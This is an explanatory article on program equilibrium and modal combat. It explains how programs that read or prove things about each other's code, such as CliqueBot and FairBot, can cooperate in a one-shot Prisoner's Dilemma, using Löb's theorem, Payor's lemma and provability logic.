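# Program equilibrium in modal combat: how programs that read each other's source code can cooperate, and why none is best against every opponent

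## What changes when the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma can read each other's programs?

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then outputs a move. Most work on it concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the programs can read each other, mutual cooperation can be stable even in a single round, without reputation or the threat of later retaliation. Modal combat is a form of this game in which each program chooses its move according to what is provable about the opponent's moves. Some of these programs cooperate with opponents whose code looks nothing like their own, yet never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. But none is best against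 every opponent, because for each program there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with another program.

### The payoffs, and the case for defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma grew out of work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the story about prison sentences come from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. Only the payoffs matter to the game. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses the payoffs below, as does *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

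| | Column cooperates (C) | Column defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates (C)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects (D)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is one point better in either case, so it dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. Critch describes the temptation to defect as an exchange in which a player who switches from C to D gains 1 unit and destroys 2 of the opponent's units.

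The argument holds Column's move fixed and compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0. It never compares 2 with 1, the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because Row's choice cannot change Column's move. Anyone defending cooperation in a single round has to supply a way for Row's choice to affect Column's.

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating, which Howard retells. It holds that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum. Column will therefore decide whatever Row decides, so Row is choosing between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the claim that similarity alone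 is enough as very controversial. Part of the problem is that the argument depends on the word "rational", which nobody has defined precisely enough, and on a similarity that neither player can inspect. Howard dropped the assumption of rationality and studied programs instead of people, since one can check whether two programs are alike.

### A game between programs

In the new game, each player submits a program, and a computer runs each program with the other's source code as input. X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes when it plays program Y. If Row submits X and Column submits Y, Row plays X(Y), Column plays Y(X), and the table above gives the payoffs. The players still choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's programs. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces the possibility to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions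 and a file that other programs can open and compare.

The payoffs are defined only if every program halts and outputs a move. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a programming language without loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead allows only sets of programs that halt when given one another's source code.

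A pair of programs (X, Y), with X submitted by Row and Y by Column, is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can earn more by switching to a different program while the other player's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs.

The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot does read its input: it cooperates if the opponent's source code is an exact copy of its own, and otherwise defects. (Howard called it MIRROR and Critch calls it IsMeBot.) Here is what the row program earns against each of the three:

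| | against CliqueBot | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When two copies of CliqueBot meet, their texts match, so both output C and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program Z, the texts differ, and CliqueBot defects without examining what Z does. Z then earns 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, at least one point less than the player got with CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, and a strict one because any player who deviates does worse.

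The payoffs are the same as before, so defecting against a cooperator still yields 3. But no program can get that 3 from CliqueBot, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and those copies cooperate too. Row's choice of program now affects Column's move, which the dominance argument assumed could not happen. CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

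Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium as well. Duclaux and colleagues prove the general version: any pair of fixed moves that is stable in the original game remains stable when programs that always make those moves replace them. So letting programs read each other adds a good outcome without abolishing the bad one. The bad one is only weakly stable, though. A player who faces DefectBot and swaps DefectBot for CliqueBot still earns 1, and in the table CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in every column. (That ordering depends on the three opponents in the table. An opponent that cooperated with DefectBot and defected against CliqueBot would upset it.)

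Howard gave the example of a tournament with five copies of the always-defecting program and five of CliqueBot, in which every entrant plays every other once. A defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with its opponent's, but a full copy inside the program would have to contain a further copy, and so on. The standard solution, *quining*, is to write the program in two parts, a set of instructions and the same instructions again in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's code consists of the quoted passage, once without the quotation marks and once with them. Howard printed such an algorithm in English and a working version in BASIC. A result called the diagonal lemma provides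 the same kind of self-reference for formulas of arithmetic.

### Four authors, twenty years

The earliest version seems to be "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", an unpublished 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee of the University of Western Ontario. Howard learned of it just before his own article went to print, and added a note acknowledging that McAfee had independently found both the self-recognising program and its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

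In *Modeling Rational Players*, whose first part appeared in 1987, the economist Ken Binmore modelled players as computing machines that exchange Gödel numbers before the game. Each player's Gödel number encodes the text of its program. Howard credits Binmore with the picture of players who wear these numbers on their foreheads. But as Barasz and colleagues point out, Binmore's analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. In the passage they quote, he insists that a rational player must be able to exploit bad play, and that doing well against opponents who reason the same way is not enough. CliqueBot meets part of this demand, since it scores 3 points against CooperateBot, but it does so by defecting against every unfamiliar program, not by noticing that CooperateBot is exploitable.

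Howard's 1988 article contains the argument for cooperation in roughly its modern form. He concluded only that cooperation in a single round can be sensible under certain assumptions, and he thought there might be no program that is best against every population of opponents. He noted that in a population made up entirely of CliqueBots, every game ends in cooperation and a small group of invaders does badly.

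Tennenholtz named program equilibrium and gave its general definition in 2004, and showed that the method applies well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

### One changed comment

CliqueBot compares only text. Suppose CliqueBot′ is a copy of CliqueBot with an added comment, a line for human readers that the computer skips. CliqueBot′ works the same way, but it looks for its own text, including the comment. When the two meet, neither finds an exact copy, so both defect and each player gets 1. The comment example comes from Critch. Howard made the same point with a few extra spaces, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, made it with a program that does the same job in another programming language.

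If five authors in Howard's tournament had each formatted the self-recognising program differently, no two would have matched, and each would have finished with 9 points, the same as the defectors. To benefit from the equilibrium, players must agree on the program's exact text before they play, and the definition of program equilibrium doesn't specify how. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

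One might also object that two identical programs are really a single player and so face no dilemma. Howard answered with two examples of cooperation between plainly distinct programs. In the first, two programs cooperate if their subroutines for the Prisoner's Dilemma match, even if the rest of their code differs. In the second, two different programs, P and Q, cooperate with each other although neither cooperates with its own copy. Both examples still require the matching subroutine or the partner's text to be fixed in advance. Nakayama extended Howard's program to cooperate with a whole class of similar programs. A program could also be given a list of approved source codes, but Barasz and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because someone outside the program still has to do all the reasoning about which programs belong on the list.

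It would be better to judge an opponent by its behaviour, and the obvious way to find out what a program does is to run it. Consider the program "run the opponent on my source code and copy its move". It responds as one would want to both CooperateBot and DefectBot. The simulation returns C for CooperateBot, so the program cooperates, and D for DefectBot, so it defects.

When two such programs, X and Y, play each other, X starts by running Y(X) to find its move. But Y(X) starts by running X(Y), which runs Y(X) again, and so on. Each simulation waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns a move.

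Howard saw the problem and concluded that the rules must set a time limit. A limit makes the programs stop, but it does not make them cooperate. He imagined a program that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the move if there is one by then, and defects if there is not. Two copies of this program both defect. Each spends N steps on its simulation before it can answer, so neither answers within the N steps that the other allows. A program with a larger N can forecast one with a smaller N, which gives a hierarchy with no top, and in Howard's words "no godlike program superior to all others". (There are simulating programs that avoid the regress, for instance by occasionally acting without a simulation, as Levine mentions.)

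Van der Hoek and colleagues tried to avoid running the programs by treating them as a pair of conditions on the moves and looking for moves that satisfy both. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several solutions or none. For example, if X copies Y and Y copies X, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both conditions. If X copies Y while Y does the opposite of X, no pair of moves satisfies both.

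It is often possible to prove what a program will output without running it, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair. A program could therefore check instead whether there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Modal combat starts from FairBot, the program that cooperates exactly when such a proof exists.

### Truth, proof and proof about proof

A proof needs axioms, and the usual choice here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and Gödel numbering assigns a number to each string. Both X(Y) = C and the claim that a certain string is a valid proof can then be written as statements about numbers.

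For any sentence φ of arithmetic, □φ is the sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA". The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ¬ for "not". So ¬□⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, in other words that PA is consistent. It is easy to run together three claims about a sentence φ:

- *φ is true.* If φ is X(Y) = C, this means that X does in fact cooperate with Y.
- *PA proves φ.* A finite proof of φ from the axioms of PA exists. As Levine explains, this is a statement that a mathematician makes from outside PA, about PA.
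- *PA proves □φ.* From the axioms of PA one can derive the arithmetical sentence that a proof of φ exists.

If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a proof line by line is a finite calculation and PA is strong enough to reproduce any finite calculation.

Modal combat relies on *soundness*, the assumption that every sentence PA proves is true. If a program cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA is sound, then the opponent really does cooperate, so the program is unexploitable. Soundness also implies that if PA proves □φ, then PA proves φ, because □φ is then true, which means that a proof of φ exists.

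Some true sentences cannot be proved in PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence expressing PA's consistency. Adding this true sentence to PA as an axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so adding that as an axiom gives PA+2, and so on. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

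Each new axiom has one more box than the last. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA. PA+1 would be inconsistent exactly if PA refuted that axiom, that is, if PA proved □⊥. So ¬□□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA+1, and PA+2 adds it as an axiom.

This matters even against the simplest opponent, DefectBot. It defects against every program X, which is obvious from its code. The table shows what PA and PA+1 can prove about DefectBot.

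| Sentence | True? | Does PA prove it? | Does PA+1 prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot(X) = D | yes | yes | yes |
| □[DefectBot(X) = D] | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C] | yes | no | yes |
| ¬□□⊥ | yes | no | no |

The third row is the surprising one. DefectBot never cooperates and PA is sound, so PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, yet PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA can prove that if it is inconsistent, it contains a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA could also prove that no such proof exists, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

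PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot(X) = C. PA+1 proves that there is a PA proof of DefectBot(X) = D. If PA also proved DefectBot(X) = C, it would be inconsistent, which the added axiom rules out.

Barasz and colleagues call this distinction essential, and it affects any program whose move depends on the absence of a proof. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, but proving that FairBot defects takes PA+1.

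## How can two programs cooperate when each waits for a proof about the other?

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. In symbols, with ↔ for "if and only if":

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

The definition refers to FairBot itself, and the diagonal lemma makes that possible, as it does for CliqueBot. Simple opponents cause no difficulty: FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, and defects against DefectBot. A real program could never finish the search against DefectBot, because there are infinitely many proofs to look through and none of them is the right one. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, get round this by letting their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether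 PA proves a given sentence. (A version that reads only proofs up to a certain length does finish.)

The hard case is FairBot against itself. Let φ be the sentence FairBot(FairBot) = C. FairBot's definition then becomes φ ↔ □φ, and two outcomes seem to fit it. If PA proves φ, both copies cooperate and φ is true. If PA does not prove φ, both copies defect and φ is false. Both proof searches in fact succeed, despite the apparent regress Levine describes, in which each program waits to prove something about the other, which is waiting in turn.

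But whether PA proves φ has a definite answer. The sentence φ is equivalent to the claim that φ is provable. The logician Leon Henkin had asked about such sentences, and M. H. Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves them. In an unpublished 2012 draft, Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's result to give the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission.

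### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ"), then PA proves φ.

This is surprising because □φ → φ looks like a truism. Anyone who believes that PA is sound believes it for every φ, including false ones. For example, let φ be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove the conjecture itself. One might expect an easy proof, since the implication doesn't seem to be about prime numbers.

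The proof needs three facts about □:

- *Necessitation.* If PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable.
- *Distribution.* PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of "if φ then χ" and a proof of φ, one can join them and add a line to get a proof of χ.
- *Internal necessitation.* PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, but now as a sentence that PA proves.

Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that amounts to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA proves every sentence in the table.

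| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 1, necessitation, distribution |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 2, distribution |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | internal necessitation |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | line 8, necessitation |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

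In words, suppose that there is a proof of ψ. Since ψ means "if ψ is provable, then φ", there is a proof of that statement. There is also a proof that ψ is provable, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of φ. By the assumption, φ then holds. We have now proved that if ψ is provable, then φ. This statement is ψ, so ψ is provable, and therefore φ holds.

The assumption enters only at line 6. Without it the argument stops at line 5, which says that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ and doesn't say that either proof exists. (If ψ said "if I am true" instead of "if I am provable", the argument would need no assumption and would prove every sentence there is. This is Curry's paradox. PA avoids it because no formula of arithmetic expresses truth.)

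Logicians usually read the theorem as a limit on what PA can prove about its own reliability. Levine points out the special case in which φ is the contradiction ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post on using such results in decision theory, describes a more productive reading. If φ is desirable, one can try to make □φ → φ provable in PA, and φ then follows. The code of two FairBots makes this implication provable when φ is mutual cooperation.

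### Two FairBots by different authors

When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the proof takes one step. The definition gives φ ↔ □φ, so PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. CliqueBot could already cooperate with an exact copy, though, so the more interesting match is between two FairBots that share no code. Call them FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, and let

- A be the sentence FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C,
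- B be the sentence FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C.

Barasz and colleagues argue as follows, with ∧ for "and". PA proves each line.

1. □A → B and □B → A. The two programs' definitions say this: FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ does, and the other way round.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both programs cooperate contains a proof for each.
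4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

So there are PA proofs that FairBot₁ cooperates and that FairBot₂ cooperates. Each program cooperates because there is a proof that the other does, and each player gets 2.

Each program goes through the possible proofs one by one until it finds one it can use. FairBot₁ needs a proof of B, which is a finite string of symbols that exists whether or not anyone runs FairBot₂. So FairBot₁ doesn't have to wait for FairBot₂ to finish, as it would if it simulated its opponent. The proof uses only the fact that FairBot₂'s search would succeed if there were a proof to find, so it doesn't have to follow that search step by step.

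### Where soundness comes in

FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates *only if* PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and PA is sound. The argument for mutual cooperation doesn't need soundness. It uses the other half of FairBot's definition, which says that FairBot cooperates *if* there is such a proof. The proofs only have to exist, because FairBot's move doesn't depend on whether their conclusions are true.

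Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If one player switches to another program Z, Z cannot defect against FairBot and get 3, because FairBot is unexploitable. The best Z can get is 2, the same as before. Unlike the equilibrium with two CliqueBots, this one is not strict, because Z also gets 2 if PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot. This is a drawback of tolerating unfamiliar code, but a small one, because a player who deviates in this way does not harm the other.

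### Different code, different languages, different axioms

The proof that FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ cooperate uses their code only in line 1, which requires only that each program cooperates if a certain proof exists. The programs can therefore have different comments, variable names and programming languages, as long as PA can prove that each does what FairBot does. Barasz and colleagues add that the two programs can even use different Gödel numberings, a difference that would make two CliqueBots defect.

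The two FairBots can search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems contain all the axioms of PA. Any proof in PA is then also a proof in each system. So if PA proves A, FairBot₂ finds a proof of A in its own system and cooperates, which gives □A → B, where □ still means provability in PA. The same reasoning gives □B → A. The rest of the argument takes place inside PA and ends with PA proofs of A and B, so each FairBot can find the proof it needs.

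In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot looks for proofs in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other looks for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These axioms contradict each other, but the two FairBots still cooperate because sharing PA is enough. In general, the two programs need a shared system in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove the facts in line 1.

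The FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA) can be exploited because its added axiom, that PA is inconsistent, is false. For example, an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, because PA is consistent. But the false axiom implies that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that the opponent cooperates. This FairBot finds that proof, cooperates and gets 0. A FairBot is safe only if what it proves about its opponent is true, and a consistent system can still be unsound, meaning that it proves some false statements.

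### What breaks the tie

The argument above proves that two FairBots cooperate, but mutual defection also seemed to fit their definitions. Why can't we prove that instead?

The same argument fails with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Its first step would have to be "if PA proves that FairBot₂ defects, then FairBot₁ defects". FairBot₁ defects when there is *no* proof that FairBot₂ cooperates. A proof that FairBot₂ defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA therefore cannot prove this first step, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

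One can build a program for which the opening line is available. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it:

CupodBot(X) = D ↔ □[X(CupodBot) = D]

Two separately written CupodBots defect against each other, and each player gets 1. This happens even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot, since it gives an opponent the benefit of the doubt. Let A′ be the sentence that the first CupodBot defects, and B′ the sentence that the second defects. Their definitions give □A′ → B′ and □B′ → A′. These have the same form as line 1 of the FairBot proof, so the remaining lines follow as before, and PA proves A′ ∧ B′.

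| | Default move | What it looks for | Result against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | defect | a proof that the opponent cooperates | both cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | cooperate | a proof that the opponent defects | both defect |

Löb's theorem can thus lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. If each program responds to a proof of the other's move by making the same move, both end up making it. Two FairBots cooperate because each responds to a proof of cooperation by cooperating, while two CupodBots defect because each responds to a proof of defection by defecting. Barasz and colleagues attribute this difference to FairBot's "positive criterion for action". Neither program ever makes its default move against its own kind, even though that move seems to express its attitude to strangers.

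CupodBot is also exploitable, for example by FairBot. CupodBot cooperates only when PA has no proof that its opponent defects. PA never proves that a statement has no proof in PA, because that would prove PA's own consistency. So PA never proves that CupodBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. FairBot's defection also depends on the absence of a proof, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects either. CupodBot therefore cooperates, and it gets 0 while FairBot gets 3.

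### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch later described a way to prove cooperation using a lemma by James Payor, which states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The lemma's proof has six lines, and again PA proves each of them.

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology: if x is true, then "if anything, then x" is true.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
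3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains this in terms of a group. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if there is a proof that it will cooperate, it will. The assumption is that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy (line 2), so it cooperates (line 3). The group is therefore trustworthy (line 4). Since we have proved this, the group is *provably* trustworthy, and so it cooperates.

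Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so we could apply that theorem there and conclude x. The lemma therefore proves nothing that Löb's theorem would not, but its proof needs neither a specially built sentence ψ nor internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes that the lemma thus holds in every normal modal logic, meaning for any reading of □ that obeys necessitation and distribution, while Löb's theorem holds only in some of these logics.

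In Critch's version, each member of a group cooperates if it can prove □E → E, where E is the sentence that everyone cooperates. The group then satisfies the lemma's assumption, □(□E → E) → E, so E follows. Critch states the result for three programs, which may use different extensions of PA. In that case, □E means that all three systems can prove E.

For two players there is a version with a simpler condition, which Payor discusses in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. If A says that the program cooperates and B that its opponent does, the program follows the rule

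A ↔ □(□A → B)

It cooperates if and only if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would be enough for the opponent to cooperate. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* states much the same rule in terms of betrayal, which means defecting against someone despite a proof that they cooperate. A fair player defects if and only if its opponent might betray it.

This is appealing because it looks more like a decision. One commenter on Critch's post complained that provability in the Löbian proof is merely self-fulfilling, and wanted programs to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. But → is a weak substitute for "would lead to". An implication with a false first half counts as true, so the program would also cooperate if PA proved that no proof of A exists. Another commenter thought it self-destructive to build a program this way. In practice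 this does no damage, since PA never proves that a proof does not exist.

How different is this program from FairBot? As a strategy, not at all. A comment under Critch's post contains the argument, which has two halves:

- Suppose PA proves B. Then it also proves □A → B, so the program cooperates. This gives □B → A.
- Suppose the program cooperates. A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □, so by internal necessitation A implies □A, and then □□A. But A also implies □(□A → B), and distribution turns this into □□A → □B. So A → □B.

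Together they give A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. The program therefore cooperates exactly when FairBot does, and it is unexploitable for the same reason and under the same assumption of soundness. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented the "Payorian FairBot" as a different kind of FairBot with a more natural line of reasoning. A follow-up post from July 2026 is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

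So proponents can claim a better proof, and possibly a better starting point for programs that work with probabilities. Critch estimates that the proof is a third as long, at about 6 lines of logic compared with about 18 for an argument that also has to prove Löb's theorem. Payor was less sure that the idea itself was new. While writing up his constructions, he noticed that the core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem", and he showed that the same device gives a short proof of that theorem.

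The hope of extending Payor's lemma to probabilities comes from a weakness in Löb's theorem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that someone can be confident that their opinion of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely, so a probabilistic version of "if you trust your belief in x, you believe x" fails. The post also calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, because small differences in the strength of the players' proof systems can destroy it. This claim is too strong for FairBot, which cooperates across incompatible proof systems, but it is more plausible for the post's main concern, a general procedure that looks for the best provable consequence of each action. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claims that a version of the lemma holds for probabilities and allows groups to cooperate under uncertainty, but an author's note added later calls the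 post's framing somewhat confused.

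## What is a modal agent, and how is a match between two of them calculated?

Each match so far has needed its own proof, but for a large class of programs, one can calculate the result of any match between them by filling in a small table by hand. Barasz and colleagues named these programs *modal agents*, after modal logic, the branch of logic that studies operators such as □.

### Strategies written as formulas

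Let p stand for "the opponent cooperates with me". FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves p, so the formula □p describes its strategy. CupodBot defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, so it cooperates exactly when ¬□¬p is true. CooperateBot's formula is ⊤, which is always true, and DefectBot's is ⊥, which is always false.

A formula can also mention how the opponent plays against other programs. Let q stand for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". TrollBot has the formula □q, so it cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

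| Program | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| CupodBot | ¬□¬p | 0 |
| TrollBot | □q | 1 |

In all five formulas, every mention of an opponent's move is inside a box. Logicians call such formulas *fully modalized*. This condition rules out the bare formulas p ("copy the opponent's move") and ¬p ("do the opposite"), the two strategies that caused the trouble in van der Hoek and colleagues' approach.

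Here is the definition in full. A program X is a modal agent if there are a fully modalized formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every program Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C)

*Rank* makes the word "simpler" precise. An agent of rank 0 has an empty list, so its formula mentions only the opponent's move against the agent itself. An agent of rank k may list only agents of rank below k. TrollBot has rank 1 because it lists DefectBot, which has rank 0. Without this rule two agents could each appear in the other's definition, and the definitions would go round in a circle. (An online introduction, Arbital's *Modal combat*, gives this definition and then a second one, in which rank is the number of nested boxes. The two conflict, since □□p has two nested boxes but mentions no other agent.)

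The formula may also mention the agent's own move, but only inside a box. Barasz and colleagues prove that one can always rewrite such a formula without that mention. For example, Payor's rule, A ↔ □(□A → B), reduces to FairBot's A ↔ □B.

A modal formula cannot express a claim about all programs. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with Y if and only if some formal system proves both that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates. Unexploitability is a claim about every opponent Y could meet, so this definition cannot be written as a modal formula. The benefit of the restriction is that the logic is decidable (Arbital), so a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

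*Modal combat* is the game in which each player submits a modal agent.

### Why every match has exactly one result

The logic for these formulas is Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. *A primer on provability logic* describes it as propositional logic plus one operator, □, read as "provable". GL has the rules of necessitation and distribution and one more axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem written as a sentence. If GL proves a formula, then replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic always gives a theorem of PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves a formula if PA proves every sentence we can get from it this way.

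Now take FairBot against CupodBot. Let A be the sentence that FairBot cooperates and B the sentence that CupodBot does. Their formulas give A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A, and substituting the right-hand side of the second equivalence for B gives

A ↔ □¬□¬A

This equation has A on both sides. GL has two theorems about such equations, and both require every p in the formula φ(p) to be inside a box.

- *Existence.* There is a formula ψ that does not contain p and for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Logicians call ψ a *fixed point* of φ.
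- *Uniqueness.* Any two fixed points are equivalent. In symbols, GL proves □⁺(p ↔ φ(p)) ∧ □⁺(p′ ↔ φ(p′)) → (p ↔ p′), where □⁺χ is short for χ ∧ □χ.

For example, FairBot's match against itself gives the equation p ↔ □p, whose solution is ⊤. The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Without the boxes, these equations would be p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies, and p ↔ ¬p, which none does.

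If the agents have higher rank, the result of X against Y also depends on side matches, in which X plays the agents on Y's list and Y plays the agents on X's. Each side match replaces one of the two agents with one of lower rank, so we can solve the lowest-ranking matches first and work upwards. This gives a sentence equivalent to X(Y) = C that contains only ⊥, logical connectives and boxes. The sentence is either true or false, and it depends only on the agents' formulas.

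### Modal agents respond only to behaviour

Barasz and colleagues call two programs Y and Z *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every program W, PA proves Y(W) = C ↔ Z(W) = C. Every modal agent X makes the same move against two such programs. To find X's move against Y, we fill in X's formula with Y's moves against X and against the agents on X's list. To find X's move against Z, we use Z's moves instead. By assumption, PA proves that each entry for Y is equivalent to the corresponding entry for Z. The equivalence also holds inside boxes, because if PA proves a ↔ b, then by necessitation and distribution it proves □a ↔ □b. So PA proves that the two completed formulas are equivalent, and therefore that X(Y) = C ↔ X(Z) = C.

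It follows that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. A copy of CliqueBot can have an added comment but still compare its opponent with the text of the *original* CliqueBot. (CliqueBot′, described earlier, looks for its own text instead, so it doesn't behave like CliqueBot.) CliqueBot and this copy both cooperate only with the original, so they are behaviourally equivalent. But CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the copy.

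By definition, a modal agent's move depends on what PA proves about its opponent, so it can play differently against two programs that both always defect. The program with the formula □⊥ cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. It defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does, but PA cannot prove this. The agent with the formula □¬p, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects, therefore cooperates with DefectBot and defects against the other program.

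### Calculating a match by levels

The fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution, but finding it by rewriting formulas is slow and error-prone. Ordinary propositional logic has truth tables for this purpose, and *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares them to the method that modal logicians use, Kripke semantics. For modal agents the method comes down to a row of levels, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one rule:

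□φ holds at a level if φ holds at every lower level.

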